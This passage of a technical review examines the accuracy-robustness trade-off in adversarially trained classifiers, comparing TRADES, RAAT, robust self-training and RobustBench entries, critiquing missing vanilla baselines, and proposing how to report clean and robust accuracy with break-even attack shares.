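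A constant classifier has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero, and Zhang and colleagues give an example in which it also has the highest possible robust accuracy. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label switches every ε. A classifier that follows these labels exactly has 100% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is 0% because an attacker who can move inputs by up to ε can push any of them across a switch. The constant classifier scores 50% on both. No classifier can have higher robust accuracy, because two points ε apart have different labels and the attacker can move either one to the other, so a classifier can be robustly correct on at most one of them.

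Their training method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term in the loss:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f(X), Y) + \beta \max_{\lVert X'-X\rVert \le \varepsilon} L(f(X), f(X'))\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image X with label Y. The second measures how far the prediction on an altered image X′ can move from the prediction on X. β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, is the weight on the second term.

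The gradient of the second term is zero at X, so each training step first adds a little random noise to the image. The method then runs PGD to find the altered image whose prediction differs most from the prediction on X, and updates the network on both terms. In the example with alternating labels, the solution approaches the fully accurate classifier as β goes to zero and the constant classifier as β goes to infinity.

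Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several values of β and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The last two columns below are calculated from their results. Moving to the next β raises overall accuracy, (1 − p)C + pR, when p, now the share of inputs under attack, is above the break-even share.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust points gained per clean point lost | Break-even share |
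|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | – | – |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 6.4 | 14% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 2.7 | 27% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 2.0 | 34% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 1.0 | 49% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 0.5 | 68% |

The first gains in robustness reduce clean accuracy less than later ones do. Raising β in TRADES from 3 to 5 raises overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than two thirds of all inputs. On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. A paper that uses TRADES should therefore report β, and preferably results at several values, since a large loss of clean accuracy may reflect a high setting.

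A weak attack can hide this trade-off. A larger network had 88.64% clean accuracy when trained with β = 1 and 84.92% with β = 6. Under 1,000 steps of PGD, the β = 6 network was more robust, at 56.43% against 48.90%. Under another attack, which lowered each network's accuracy by less than five points, the β = 1 network scored higher, at 84.03% against 81.24%, because accuracy under such a weak attack mostly reflects clean accuracy.

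The second term also ignores the true label, so it rewards stable predictions even when they are wrong. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes how a later method, MART, addresses this weakness by treating correctly classified and misclassified training images differently.

### Classes in image data sets are far apart

In both theoretical examples, an attacker can make one class look like another within the budget. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether this is possible in four image data sets by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest such distance for training images and for test images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into broader ones.

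| Data set | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance, training images | Smallest distance, test to training | Training distance divided by 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

In CIFAR-10, any two training pictures from different classes differ by at least 54 steps out of 255 in some pixel value, while an attacker with the usual budget can change each value by only 8. The 54-step minimum excludes a handful of bad examples, such as the same picture stored twice with different labels.

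Yang and colleagues then proved that if all classes are at least 2r apart from each other, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust up to r. This classifier picks the class nearest to the input. If an image from class A is changed by less than r, it is still less than r from class A and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still picks A.

The proof assumes a classifier built from every possible image of each class, but the measurements cover only the images in the data set. Separation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The trade-off is unavoidable in the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, yet with 10,000 weak features, a sample of any practical size would pass the separation test. This is because each feature has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so any two inputs almost certainly differ by more than 3, or 25 times 2ε, in at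 least one feature.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove that perfect accuracy and robustness are possible on new images. They argue that the example of Tsipras and colleagues is unrealistic for images because its classes overlap and its perturbation budget is large compared with the distance between the class means. Their argument is plausible, but it depends on the sampled images representing all the images a classifier might be given.

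Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, conclude that an accurate and robust classifier exists, namely the human. If a perturbation is too small for people to notice, a person who labels the original correctly will also label the altered version correctly. Tsipras and colleagues reply to this argument that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. Human vision therefore shows that robustness is possible at human accuracy, but leaves open whether it is possible at the accuracy of the best ordinary network.

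### Networks trained on the test set

A perfect classifier might exist but be too complicated for a neural network. To test this, Yang and colleagues trained standard networks with access to the test images of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Every network had at least 99.99% clean accuracy and, at the usual budgets listed above, at least 99.9% robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network classified every unmodified test image correctly and withstood the attack on 99.99% of them.

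The networks were tested on the images they were trained on, so these scores don't measure performance on new images. The robust accuracies come from attacks, so they aren't proofs. Still, the experiment makes it unlikely that these networks are too small to be both accurate and robust on a data set of this size. By contrast, the tiny MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues ended up predicting a single class for every image.

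Networks trained in the normal way, without the test images, did much worse. On CIFAR-10, a network with plain adversarial training withstood a 10-step PGD attack on about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of the test images. Its clean accuracy was 99.8% on training images and 83.5% on test images, compared with 93.8% on test images for an ordinary network.

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce this gap with dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. For TRADES with β = 3 on SVHN, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Because both improved, the original network can't have been at the limit of what the task allows. For plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, however, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

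### Why correct extra data can raise the error

Adversarial training adds altered images with correct labels to the training data. Raghunathan and colleagues use a small linear regression to show how adding correct data can do harm. The true output is x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂ + x₃θ₃, with no noise. Of all the weights that fit the data, the learner chooses those with the smallest sum of squares.

Suppose the true values of θ₁ and θ₂ are 1 and 0. The only training input is (0, 0, 1), which fixes θ₃ but doesn't constrain the other two weights. The learner therefore sets both to 0, which is correct for θ₂ but wrong for θ₁.

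Now add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct output, 1. The learner needs θ₁ + θ₂ = 1, and the smallest such weights are 0.5 and 0.5. The estimate of θ₁ has improved but the estimate of θ₂ has got worse. If the average values of x₁² and x₂² on new inputs are 1 and 10, and the features are uncorrelated, the mean squared error is

- 1 × 1² + 10 × 0² = 1 without the extra input;
- 1 × 0.5² + 10 × 0.5² = 2.75 with it.

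The true weights fit the extra data perfectly, yet the error nearly tripled. Inputs that covered all three directions would determine every weight and remove the error. The trade-off here comes from too little data combined with the learner's preference for small weights.

If the same thing happens in image classifiers, training for robustness should reduce clean accuracy less as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10, where the difference in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training fell as they added labelled images. They suggest that the difference might vanish with unlimited data, but they are extrapolating from a data set of 50,000 training images.

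Tsipras and colleagues observed nearly the opposite. With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, mainly on MNIST, and it reduced clean accuracy only as the training set grew. The two findings may be compatible. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Min and colleagues (2020) in which, for small perturbations, the gap first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero. In that analysis, the trade-off remains even with unlimited data if perturbations are large enough to change the true label.

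#### Using unlabelled images

Robust self-training supplies more data without more human labelling:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network on both sets, with a loss that counts errors on both the original and the altered images.

For noiseless linear regression, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that a version of this method never has higher clean error than the ordinary estimator, and that its robust error equals its clean error. They also tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

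| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Adding robust self-training to PGD adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 12.7 points. The gap in clean accuracy between the robust network and an ordinary network trained on the same data fell from 7.9 to 4.6 points.

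The unlabelled images probably account for much of the gain. When Yang and colleagues ran a version of the method with only labelled images, its clean accuracy was at most 1.6 points higher than plain adversarial training's, and its robust accuracy was lower.

How much clean accuracy a network loses also depends on the kind of perturbation. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts. Robust accuracy rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%. Robust self-training raised robust accuracy further, to 75.1%, and clean accuracy to 95.8%. A rotated photograph resembles one that a user might take, so training on it can also help with ordinary test images.

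### A fixed budget for every input

Chowdhury and Urner (2021) argue that robustness should not be defined with a fixed budget. In the example with alternating labels, the fully accurate classifier has 0% robust accuracy only because the budget allows perturbations large enough to change the true label, so a correct change of answer counts as an error. If the budget for each input stopped at the nearest change in the true label, the same classifier would have 100% robust accuracy and there would be no trade-off.

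Setting a separate budget for each image is difficult in practice, because nobody knows exactly where the true label changes on real images, and an evaluator could choose budgets that make a weak defence look strong. A fixed budget is easier to check and compare, as long as it is small enough not to change the label. The measured distances between classes in CIFAR-10 suggest that 8/255 is usually small enough, so the choice of definition is unlikely to explain the losses there.

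### Word substitutions in text

Certified training on text is an early example of a different cause. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers that label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker may replace any word with one of up to eight similar words. A typical review then has about 10³¹ possible versions, far too many to test one by one.

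Jia and colleagues instead worked through the network layer by layer, calculating for each value a range that covers every allowed substitution. They used the ranges at the last layer to get an upper bound on the worst possible loss, and trained the network on a weighted sum of this bound and the ordinary loss.

A convolutional network with ordinary training had 89% clean accuracy, but only 7.9% accuracy when a search algorithm chose word substitutions in the reviews. Certified training reduced clean accuracy to 81% and raised accuracy under the same attack to 75.0%. For 74.2% of the reviews, the network was provably correct on every version that the allowed substitutions could produce, so its true robust accuracy on the 1,000 reviews tested is between 74.2% and 75.0%.

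The loss of 8 points looks like a failure to fit the training data, unlike the generalisation problem in the image networks. The certified network had only 86% clean accuracy on its training reviews, less than the ordinary network had on test reviews, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might. When training accuracy is low, more reviews alone are unlikely to solve the problem. More data or stronger regularisation may help if training accuracy is high but test accuracy is low.

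Jia and colleagues also considered a simpler defence, which gives all similar words the same internal representation. But similar words form chains, so this would have merged 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into one group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". The classifier would have been robust to any substitution within that group but unable to tell praise from criticism.

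### Current methods and larger networks

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for training images on which adversarial training lowers clean accuracy without adding robustness. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and picked out the images that it classified correctly but misclassified after a perturbation of a tenth of the usual budget. Reducing the perturbations on these images during training had almost no effect on robust accuracy, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations on the remaining images greatly lowered robustness. The result partly supports the idea of a budget that varies between inputs, but only for training, because Wang and colleagues still tested at a fixed budget.

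Their method, RAAT, uses weaker perturbations on these vulnerable images and adds a second loss term. To compute this term, it makes two variants of an image, for example by cropping it differently, attacks both and blends the results. The term penalizes differences between the network's prediction on the blend and its predictions on the two unattacked variants, blended in the same proportions. Another version, RAAT++, uses more advanced loss functions.

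The table gives CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs, for ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-28-10.

| Method | Clean, ResNet-18 | Robust, ResNet-18 | Clean, WideResNet | Robust, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 82.92% | 46.74% | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% | 85.35% | 51.88% |
| MART | 77.93% | 46.70% | 82.78% | 50.89% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% | 87.54% | 51.76% |
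| RAAT++ | 79.70% | 47.50% | 82.80% | 52.10% |

RAAT slightly improves both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training. With the larger network, the gains are 0.05 and 0.8 points, respectively. Its advantage over TRADES is clearer, with 2.2 points more clean accuracy and about the same robust accuracy.

Switching to the larger network helps more than switching methods. With plain adversarial training, it adds 4.6 points of clean accuracy and 4.2 points of robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect on MNIST with TRADES at β = 6. A small network had 97.5% clean accuracy, 1.7 points below ordinary training, while a larger one had 99.6%, no lower than with ordinary training. Part of the drop in clean accuracy that appears to come from robust training can therefore be due to the network's small size.

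Wang and colleagues also report the percentage improvement of "the best of RAAT/RAAT++" over the best earlier method, separately for each measure. For the larger network on CIFAR-10, this gives small gains in both clean and robust accuracy, but no single trained network achieved both. The clean accuracy of 87.54% is from RAAT, and the robust accuracy of 52.10% is from RAAT++, whose clean accuracy is only 82.80%.

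Another comparison ranks methods by the average of their clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, RAAT comes first with an average of 42.09% (58.53% clean, 25.65% robust). An earlier method, MAIL, averages 41.59% (60.74% clean, 22.44% robust). This average is the accuracy a user would see if attackers altered half of all inputs. If they altered one input in a hundred, MAIL would be right 60.4% of the time and RAAT 58.2%.

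The plain average can also be high for a model with almost no robustness. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with 95.2% clean and 0.8% robust accuracy, averages 48.0. Wang and colleagues therefore add the harmonic mean, 2CR/(C + R), which would be 1.6 for that network, though neither average is a substitute for reporting both accuracies.

Progress is slow when the network stays the same. In a comparison on PreActResNet-18, another small network, adversarial training combined with a weight-averaging technique from 2018 reached 83.50% clean and 49.89% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A version of RAAT built on a strong 2023 method reached 82.76% and 51.65%. It gained 1.8 points of robust accuracy and lost 0.7 points of clean accuracy, a somewhat better tradeoff.

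### What theory permits and what training achieves

No theorem described here implies that a robust classifier must lose clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Yang and colleagues also cite studies that calculated the smallest robust error any classifier could have on standard data sets and found it to be zero at typical budgets. Like the separation measurements, these calculations concern the images in the data set, so they allow for a perfect classifier but don't guarantee that anyone can learn it.

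Trained networks are well below this limit. The top entry on the 2021 CIFAR-10 leaderboard had 92.23% clean accuracy and 66.56% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was about 3 points below the 95.2% of the ordinary network in the self-training experiments, and an attacker could still make it misclassify more than a quarter of the images it otherwise got right.

If one model beats another on both accuracies at the same budget, the second model's losses are not inherent to the task. The 2021 entry beats every TRADES and RAAT result for CIFAR-10 given above, so a clean accuracy of 80% or 85% at this budget reflects the network, the data or the training method. Someone limited to a small network and 50,000 images may still be unable to do much better, and their results should be compared with those of other models under the same limits.

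Authors who call a loss of clean accuracy unavoidable should therefore say under which limits. To show that the task itself makes the loss unavoidable, they need a proof that applies to the task's data and perturbation budget. To support the claim for a particular network and data set, they need to search over training methods and values of β and report clean and robust accuracy for each. If another model under the same limits does better on both, the loss was avoidable.

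## Reporting the pair and choosing a reference

Readers need to know how large a loss of clean accuracy is, whether or not it was avoidable. The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues begins with flaws that can invalidate a robustness claim, and failing to report clean accuracy is one of them. Others include a vague threat model and attacks that ignore how the defence works.

Their reason, given earlier, is that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are rare and do little harm. They also warn against following the list mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defences, including adversarial training, don't satisfy them all.

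The checklist mentions undefended models too, but for a different purpose. It advises researchers to attack a similar model without the defence, to confirm that the attack works. Researchers who have done this need only one more test run to get that model's clean accuracy, the reference that many papers leave out.

### How RobustBench ranks models

RobustBench lists clean accuracy next to two robust accuracies. One is the result of AutoAttack. The other, called "best known", is the lowest that any attack has achieved so far, and it determines the ranking. Further columns give the architecture, whether the model used extra training data, and whether the AutoAttack result may be unreliable. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on submitted figures, and they invite outsiders to try stronger attacks.

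The current rules, in the documentation by Croce and colleagues, admit only models that satisfy three conditions:

- The output generally has a non-zero gradient with respect to the input, so that gradient-based attacks have something to follow.
- The model uses no randomness when it classifies an input.
- The model does not run an optimisation procedure when it classifies an input.

None of the three rules sets a minimum clean accuracy. A constant classifier breaks the first rule because its gradient is zero everywhere, but a network that has nearly collapsed could satisfy all three. If a constant classifier were admitted to the CIFAR-10 list of April 2026, its 10% robust accuracy would put it 94th out of 100, ahead of five broken defences and an undefended network.

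The table shows some of the entries on that list, for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Rank | Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16, adversarial training | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 6 | MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 70.08% | 69.71% |
| 8 | Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% | 68.06% |
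| 99 | WideResNet-28-10, undefended | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

MeanSparse is an operation added to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. Under AutoAttack, it appears to raise robust accuracy by 1.6 points. An attack adapted to the operation lowers robust accuracy to 73.10%, below the original network's 73.71%, and clean accuracy is slightly lower too. The same happens in the other two cases where RobustBench names the original network, one on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100. These robust accuracies are all upper bounds, and the original networks may not have faced equally strong attacks, but there is no longer any evidence that MeanSparse improves them.

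When attackers alter only some inputs, a lower-ranked entry may be more accurate overall. One example is MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one. Overall accuracy is (1 − p)C + pR, where p is the share of inputs altered, C is clean accuracy and R is robust accuracy. The last column below gives the value of p above which the first-ranked model is more accurate overall. The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench, and the ImageNet figures come from the documentation.

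| Data set | First-ranked model, clean / robust | MixedNUTS, clean / robust | Rank of MixedNUTS | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.68% / 73.71% | 95.19% / 69.71% | 6 | 27% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% / 42.66% | 83.08% / 41.80% | 3 | 90% |
| ImageNet | 78.62% / 59.68% | 81.48% / 58.50% | 4 | 71% |

On CIFAR-100, the first-ranked model gains less than one point of robust accuracy over MixedNUTS and gives up almost eight points of clean accuracy.

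The leaderboard is also incomplete. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) claims to beat the previous record for robust accuracy on ImageNet by 11.4 points, but the documentation's list of ImageNet models does not include it.

### The missing undefended model

Robustness papers usually report both clean and robust accuracy, but Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, points out that they rarely give the accuracy of a comparable vanilla model, one trained without a defence. Without that figure, a reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% can't tell whether the defence lowered it by 2 points or 10.

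A recent example is a table in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), which gives the clean accuracy of four robust ImageNet networks and their accuracy under two attacks. The best of them, Swin-L, has 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% under AutoAttack, but the table has no undefended Swin-L for comparison. The study is about whether robust networks classify images as people do, so the comparison is unnecessary there, but someone choosing a network from the table would need it.

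Bunzel took 186 models from four RobustBench lists and subtracted the clean accuracy of several vanilla references:

- the best, the median and the median of the top ten models on Papers with Code, a site that collected published results;
- the best model published by the end of the same year;
- an ordinary network with the same architecture or, if no result was available, a similar one.

The table gives the mean loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. The last column leaves out the matches to merely similar networks.

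| Data set and budget | Models | Against the best | Against the median | Matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Mean losses are 7.7 to 29.5 points against the best vanilla model and 3.5 to 17.5 points against a matched one. The difference between the ranges is mostly unrelated to robustness, because the best vanilla models are often larger or trained on more data.

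The gap in clean accuracy between robust models and the best vanilla models has shrunk. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust models was 25 points below that of the year's best vanilla model in 2019 and 14 points below in 2024. On CIFAR-10, the gap fell from 12 to 8 points over the same period.

### How reliable the VanillaBench figures are

*VanillaBench* is a single-author preprint, and several of its figures need correcting. The largest problem is the matched loss on CIFAR-100. Bunzel puts a WideResNet-28-10 with 75.13% clean accuracy 20.21 points below its reference, so the reference must be 95.34%. That is his reference for the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. His CIFAR-100 reference is 80.75%. Six of the 38 models use this architecture on its own. If all six have the wrong reference, correcting it would lower the mean loss from 17.5 to about 15.2 points.

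About half of the matches (94 of 184) are proxies, which take the reference from a similar network. The CIFAR-10 reference for WideResNet-70-16 is 95.34%, taken from the smaller WideResNet-40-8, while WideResNet-28-10, which is also smaller than WideResNet-70-16, has a reference of 96.00%. A low reference makes the loss in accuracy look smaller, and three defended WideResNet-70-16 models on the ℓ2 list even appear more accurate than an undefended one.

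The 30 robust ImageNet models probably include one without a defence. RobustBench's documentation lists 29 defended ImageNet networks and an undefended ResNet-50 with 76.52% clean accuracy. Bunzel reports a mean clean accuracy of 73.12%, which matches the mean with the ResNet-50 included. Without it, the mean is 73.01%. He also finds that one ImageNet model beats its matched reference by 0.39 points, and the undefended ResNet-50 fits that margin exactly. Removing it would raise the mean matched loss only from 8.5 to 8.8 points.

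Comparing a defended model with the best vanilla model does not fairly measure how much the defence reduces clean accuracy. Bunzel tried to exclude models with extra training data, but the best accuracy on every data set is the same with and without the filter. On ImageNet, the best model is CoCa, which was trained on a huge collection of captioned web images. Bunzel acknowledges that the site's label for extra data is imperfect.

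Some captions also contradict the tables. According to one, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the mean in the first table is 87.49%. Another gives a range of 79% to 95% for clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, where the mean is 66.61%. According to the text, RobustBench has no vanilla baselines. This is true of its CIFAR-100 list, but its CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lists each include an undefended network.

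None of this overturns the main finding that robust models usually lose clean accuracy. The exact matches give the best estimate of the average loss, 4 to 14 points, but they mix current models with old and broken ones. The smallest exact-match loss on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list, 2.18 points, appears to come from a ResNet-18 with 90.84% clean accuracy but only 1.35% robust accuracy, so the small loss isn't evidence of a good defence.

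### Which vanilla model to use

The right reference depends on the claim. To show how much a defence lowers clean accuracy, researchers should train the same network on the same data with the defence removed. To decide whether to deploy a defended model, a user should compare it with the best undefended model they could run instead, even if its architecture is different.

Matching the reference network's training data to the robust model's is harder than it seems. RobustBench lists the first-ranked CIFAR-10 model as using no extra data, but its training included 300 million synthetic images. An ordinary network trained on only the 50,000 original images would therefore not be an exact match.

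Published accuracies for one architecture can also differ. Bunzel's reference for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 is 96.00%, while RobustBench's undefended copy has 94.78%. The most robust defended WideResNet-28-10 on the list has 92.16% clean accuracy, so it loses either 3.8 or 2.6 points, depending on the reference. Training the defended and undefended versions with the same code would show which figure is right.

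Clean accuracy on an ordinary test set may also understate how much accuracy a network loses through adversarial training. The RobustBench documentation reports tests of four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The undefended network classifies 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classify 38.8%, 22.0% and 31.1% correctly. On clear images, the same three networks are 5 to 9 points behind the undefended one. Adversarial training does help on average across all the types of image damage in the collection that includes the foggy images, so a report should give results for the types that users are likely to meet.

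### When the defended model makes fewer errors

Bunzel's reference for WideResNet-28-10 is a vanilla model with 96% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The second-ranked defended model on the CIFAR-10 list has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Relative to the reference, the defence lowers clean accuracy by L = 2.4 points and raises robust accuracy by G = 75.28 points.

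If attackers alter a share p of all inputs, the defended model makes (1 − p)L more errors on clean inputs and pG fewer on altered ones. The two are equal at

$$p^* = \frac{L}{L+G} = \frac{2.4}{2.4+75.28} \approx 3.1\%$$

The vanilla model classifies more inputs correctly below this share of altered inputs, and the defended model does above it. If attackers alter 1% of 10,000 inputs, the vanilla model classifies about 9,504 correctly and the defended model about 9,342. If they alter 5%, the figures are about 9,120 and 9,268.

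*When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) made a similar comparison and found a break-even share of 17% for its example. It criticises most research on attacks and defences for assuming that either all or none of the inputs are adversarial.

#### Unequal costs

An error under attack may be more or less harmful than an ordinary one. If it costs k times as much, the break-even share becomes

$$p^* = \frac{L}{L+kG}$$

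| Cost of an error under attack, relative to an ordinary error | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 24% |
| 1 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.32% |
| 100 | 0.032% |

If a successful attack lets a thief empty a bank account, while an ordinary error only makes a customer log in again, k might be 100 or more. The defence would then be worthwhile even if attackers altered only one input in 3,000. But k could be well below 1 if a successful attack gets an advertisement past a filter, while an ordinary error hides an important message.

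#### Changing the reference

The choice of vanilla reference also has a large effect. The next table assumes that costs are equal and that attackers can defeat every undefended model. It uses the defended model's best known robust accuracy of 73.10%, which raises the original break-even share from 3.1% to 3.2%.

| Vanilla reference for CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Loss | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
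| RobustBench's undefended WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 1.18 points | 1.6% |
| WideResNet-40-8 | 95.34% | 1.74 points | 2.3% |
| Bunzel's reference for WideResNet-28-10 | 96.00% | 2.40 points | 3.2% |
| Median on Papers with Code | 98.90% | 5.30 points | 6.8% |
| Best on Papers with Code | 99.50% | 5.90 points | 7.5% |

Justifying the same defended model takes nearly five times as many attacks when it is compared with the last reference as when it is compared with the first. The last two rows matter only to someone who could deploy such models.

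#### What the calculation leaves out

Robust accuracy is measured against a strong attacker with full knowledge of the model. If real attackers are weaker, the vanilla model may score above 0% on altered inputs. For example, if the vanilla model is right on half of them and the defended model is right on 90%, G is only 40 points and the break-even share rises to 5.7%.

The share p may also depend on the defence. Attackers may give up if they succeed less often, or send more inputs to make up for their failures. This is why *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* treats the problem as a game between attacker and defender.

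An error count can also understate the danger when an attacker needs only one success. With 75.28% robust accuracy, an ideal attacker who tries ten randomly chosen images has about a 94% chance of fooling the defended model at least once, if the outcomes are independent. The defence makes each attempt less likely to succeed, but it will not stop an attacker who can keep trying without penalty.

### Comparing report formats

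The simplest complete format is a table with clean and robust accuracy for the defended model, a vanilla model and a constant classifier. The vanilla row shows how much clean accuracy the defence loses, and the constant row lets readers spot a defended model that has collapsed to predicting a single class. The format's main weakness is that authors can choose a weak vanilla model, so they should say how they trained it.

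A plot of accuracy against perturbation budget gives more detail. If it starts at ε = 0, its left end is clean accuracy. A vanilla model's curve usually starts high and falls quickly, and the defence starts to help at the budget where the defended model's curve crosses it. A plot of attack success rate is less informative. If the rate counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, every curve starts at zero, whatever the clean accuracy. An accuracy plot can still mislead if it starts above ε = 0 or uses an attack that works well at only one budget.

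A Pareto plot shows each model as a point, with clean accuracy on one axis and robust accuracy on the other. On the CIFAR-10 list of April 2026, using best known robust accuracy, the frontier contains only the first-ranked model, MixedNUTS and adaptive smoothing. RobustBench's undefended network is not on it because MixedNUTS has higher clean accuracy and is also robust. A vanilla model with 96% clean accuracy would be on the frontier, so the plot should include a strong vanilla model. A model can also be on the frontier because of a negligible advantage. Adaptive smoothing's clean accuracy is only 0.04 points higher than that of MixedNUTS, and its robust accuracy is 1.65 points lower.

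A single score makes models easy to rank, but any such score favours some kind of bad model. The next table compares a constant classifier, RobustBench's undefended network and its top-ranked CIFAR-10 model.

| Score | Constant | Undefended | First-ranked | How to get a good score with a bad model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean minus robust accuracy (lower is better) | 0 | 94.8 | 20.0 | Ignore the input |
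| Robust divided by clean accuracy | 100% | 0% | 78.7% | Ignore the input |
| Clean accuracy minus the vanilla model's | −84.8 | 0 | −1.1 | Use no defence, or a weak reference |
| Plain average | 10.0 | 47.4 | 83.7 | Keep clean accuracy and give up robustness |
| Harmonic mean | 10.0 | 0 | 82.5 | Give up too much clean accuracy for robustness |
| Overall accuracy with 1% of inputs under attack | 10.0 | 93.8 | 93.5 | Choose the attack share after seeing the results |

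The harmonic mean rules out both trivial cases, but it gives robustness a weight that few users would choose. Near the first-ranked model's accuracies, one more point of robust accuracy raises the score as much as (93.68/73.71)², or about 1.6, points of clean accuracy. That weighting would be right if attackers altered 62% of all inputs. For the first-ranked CIFAR-100 model, they would have to alter 76%.

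Overall accuracy at a stated attack share is the easiest to interpret, because it predicts how often the model will be right. A report can give it for several shares but should still give clean and robust accuracy first, since readers can use them to calculate overall accuracy at any share. Bunzel likewise declines to combine his clean accuracy losses with robust accuracy, because any single number would leave out information.

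### A completed model report

The report below covers the defended model in the deployment example, with figures from RobustBench and Bunzel. The sampling margins are 95% intervals calculated from the test set size.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | CIFAR-10, ten balanced classes, 10,000 test images |
| Attacker | Full knowledge of the model, any wrong label counts, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
| Model | WideResNet-94-16 with adversarial training, MeanSparse added afterwards |
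| Additional training data | 300 million synthetic images |
| Rejected inputs | None |
| Clean accuracy | 93.60% (± 0.5 points) |
| Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | 75.28% |
| Robust accuracy, adaptive attack | 73.10% (± 0.9 points), an upper bound |
| Same network without MeanSparse | 93.68% clean, 73.71% robust |
| Vanilla model, same architecture and data | No published result found |
| Nearest vanilla model, WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% or 96.00% clean, depending on the source; 0% robust |
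| Constant classifier | 10% clean, 10% robust |
| Loss of clean accuracy | 1.2 to 2.4 points |
| Break-even share at equal costs | 1.6% to 3.2% |
| Accuracy on fog, blur and similar damage | Not in RobustBench's list |

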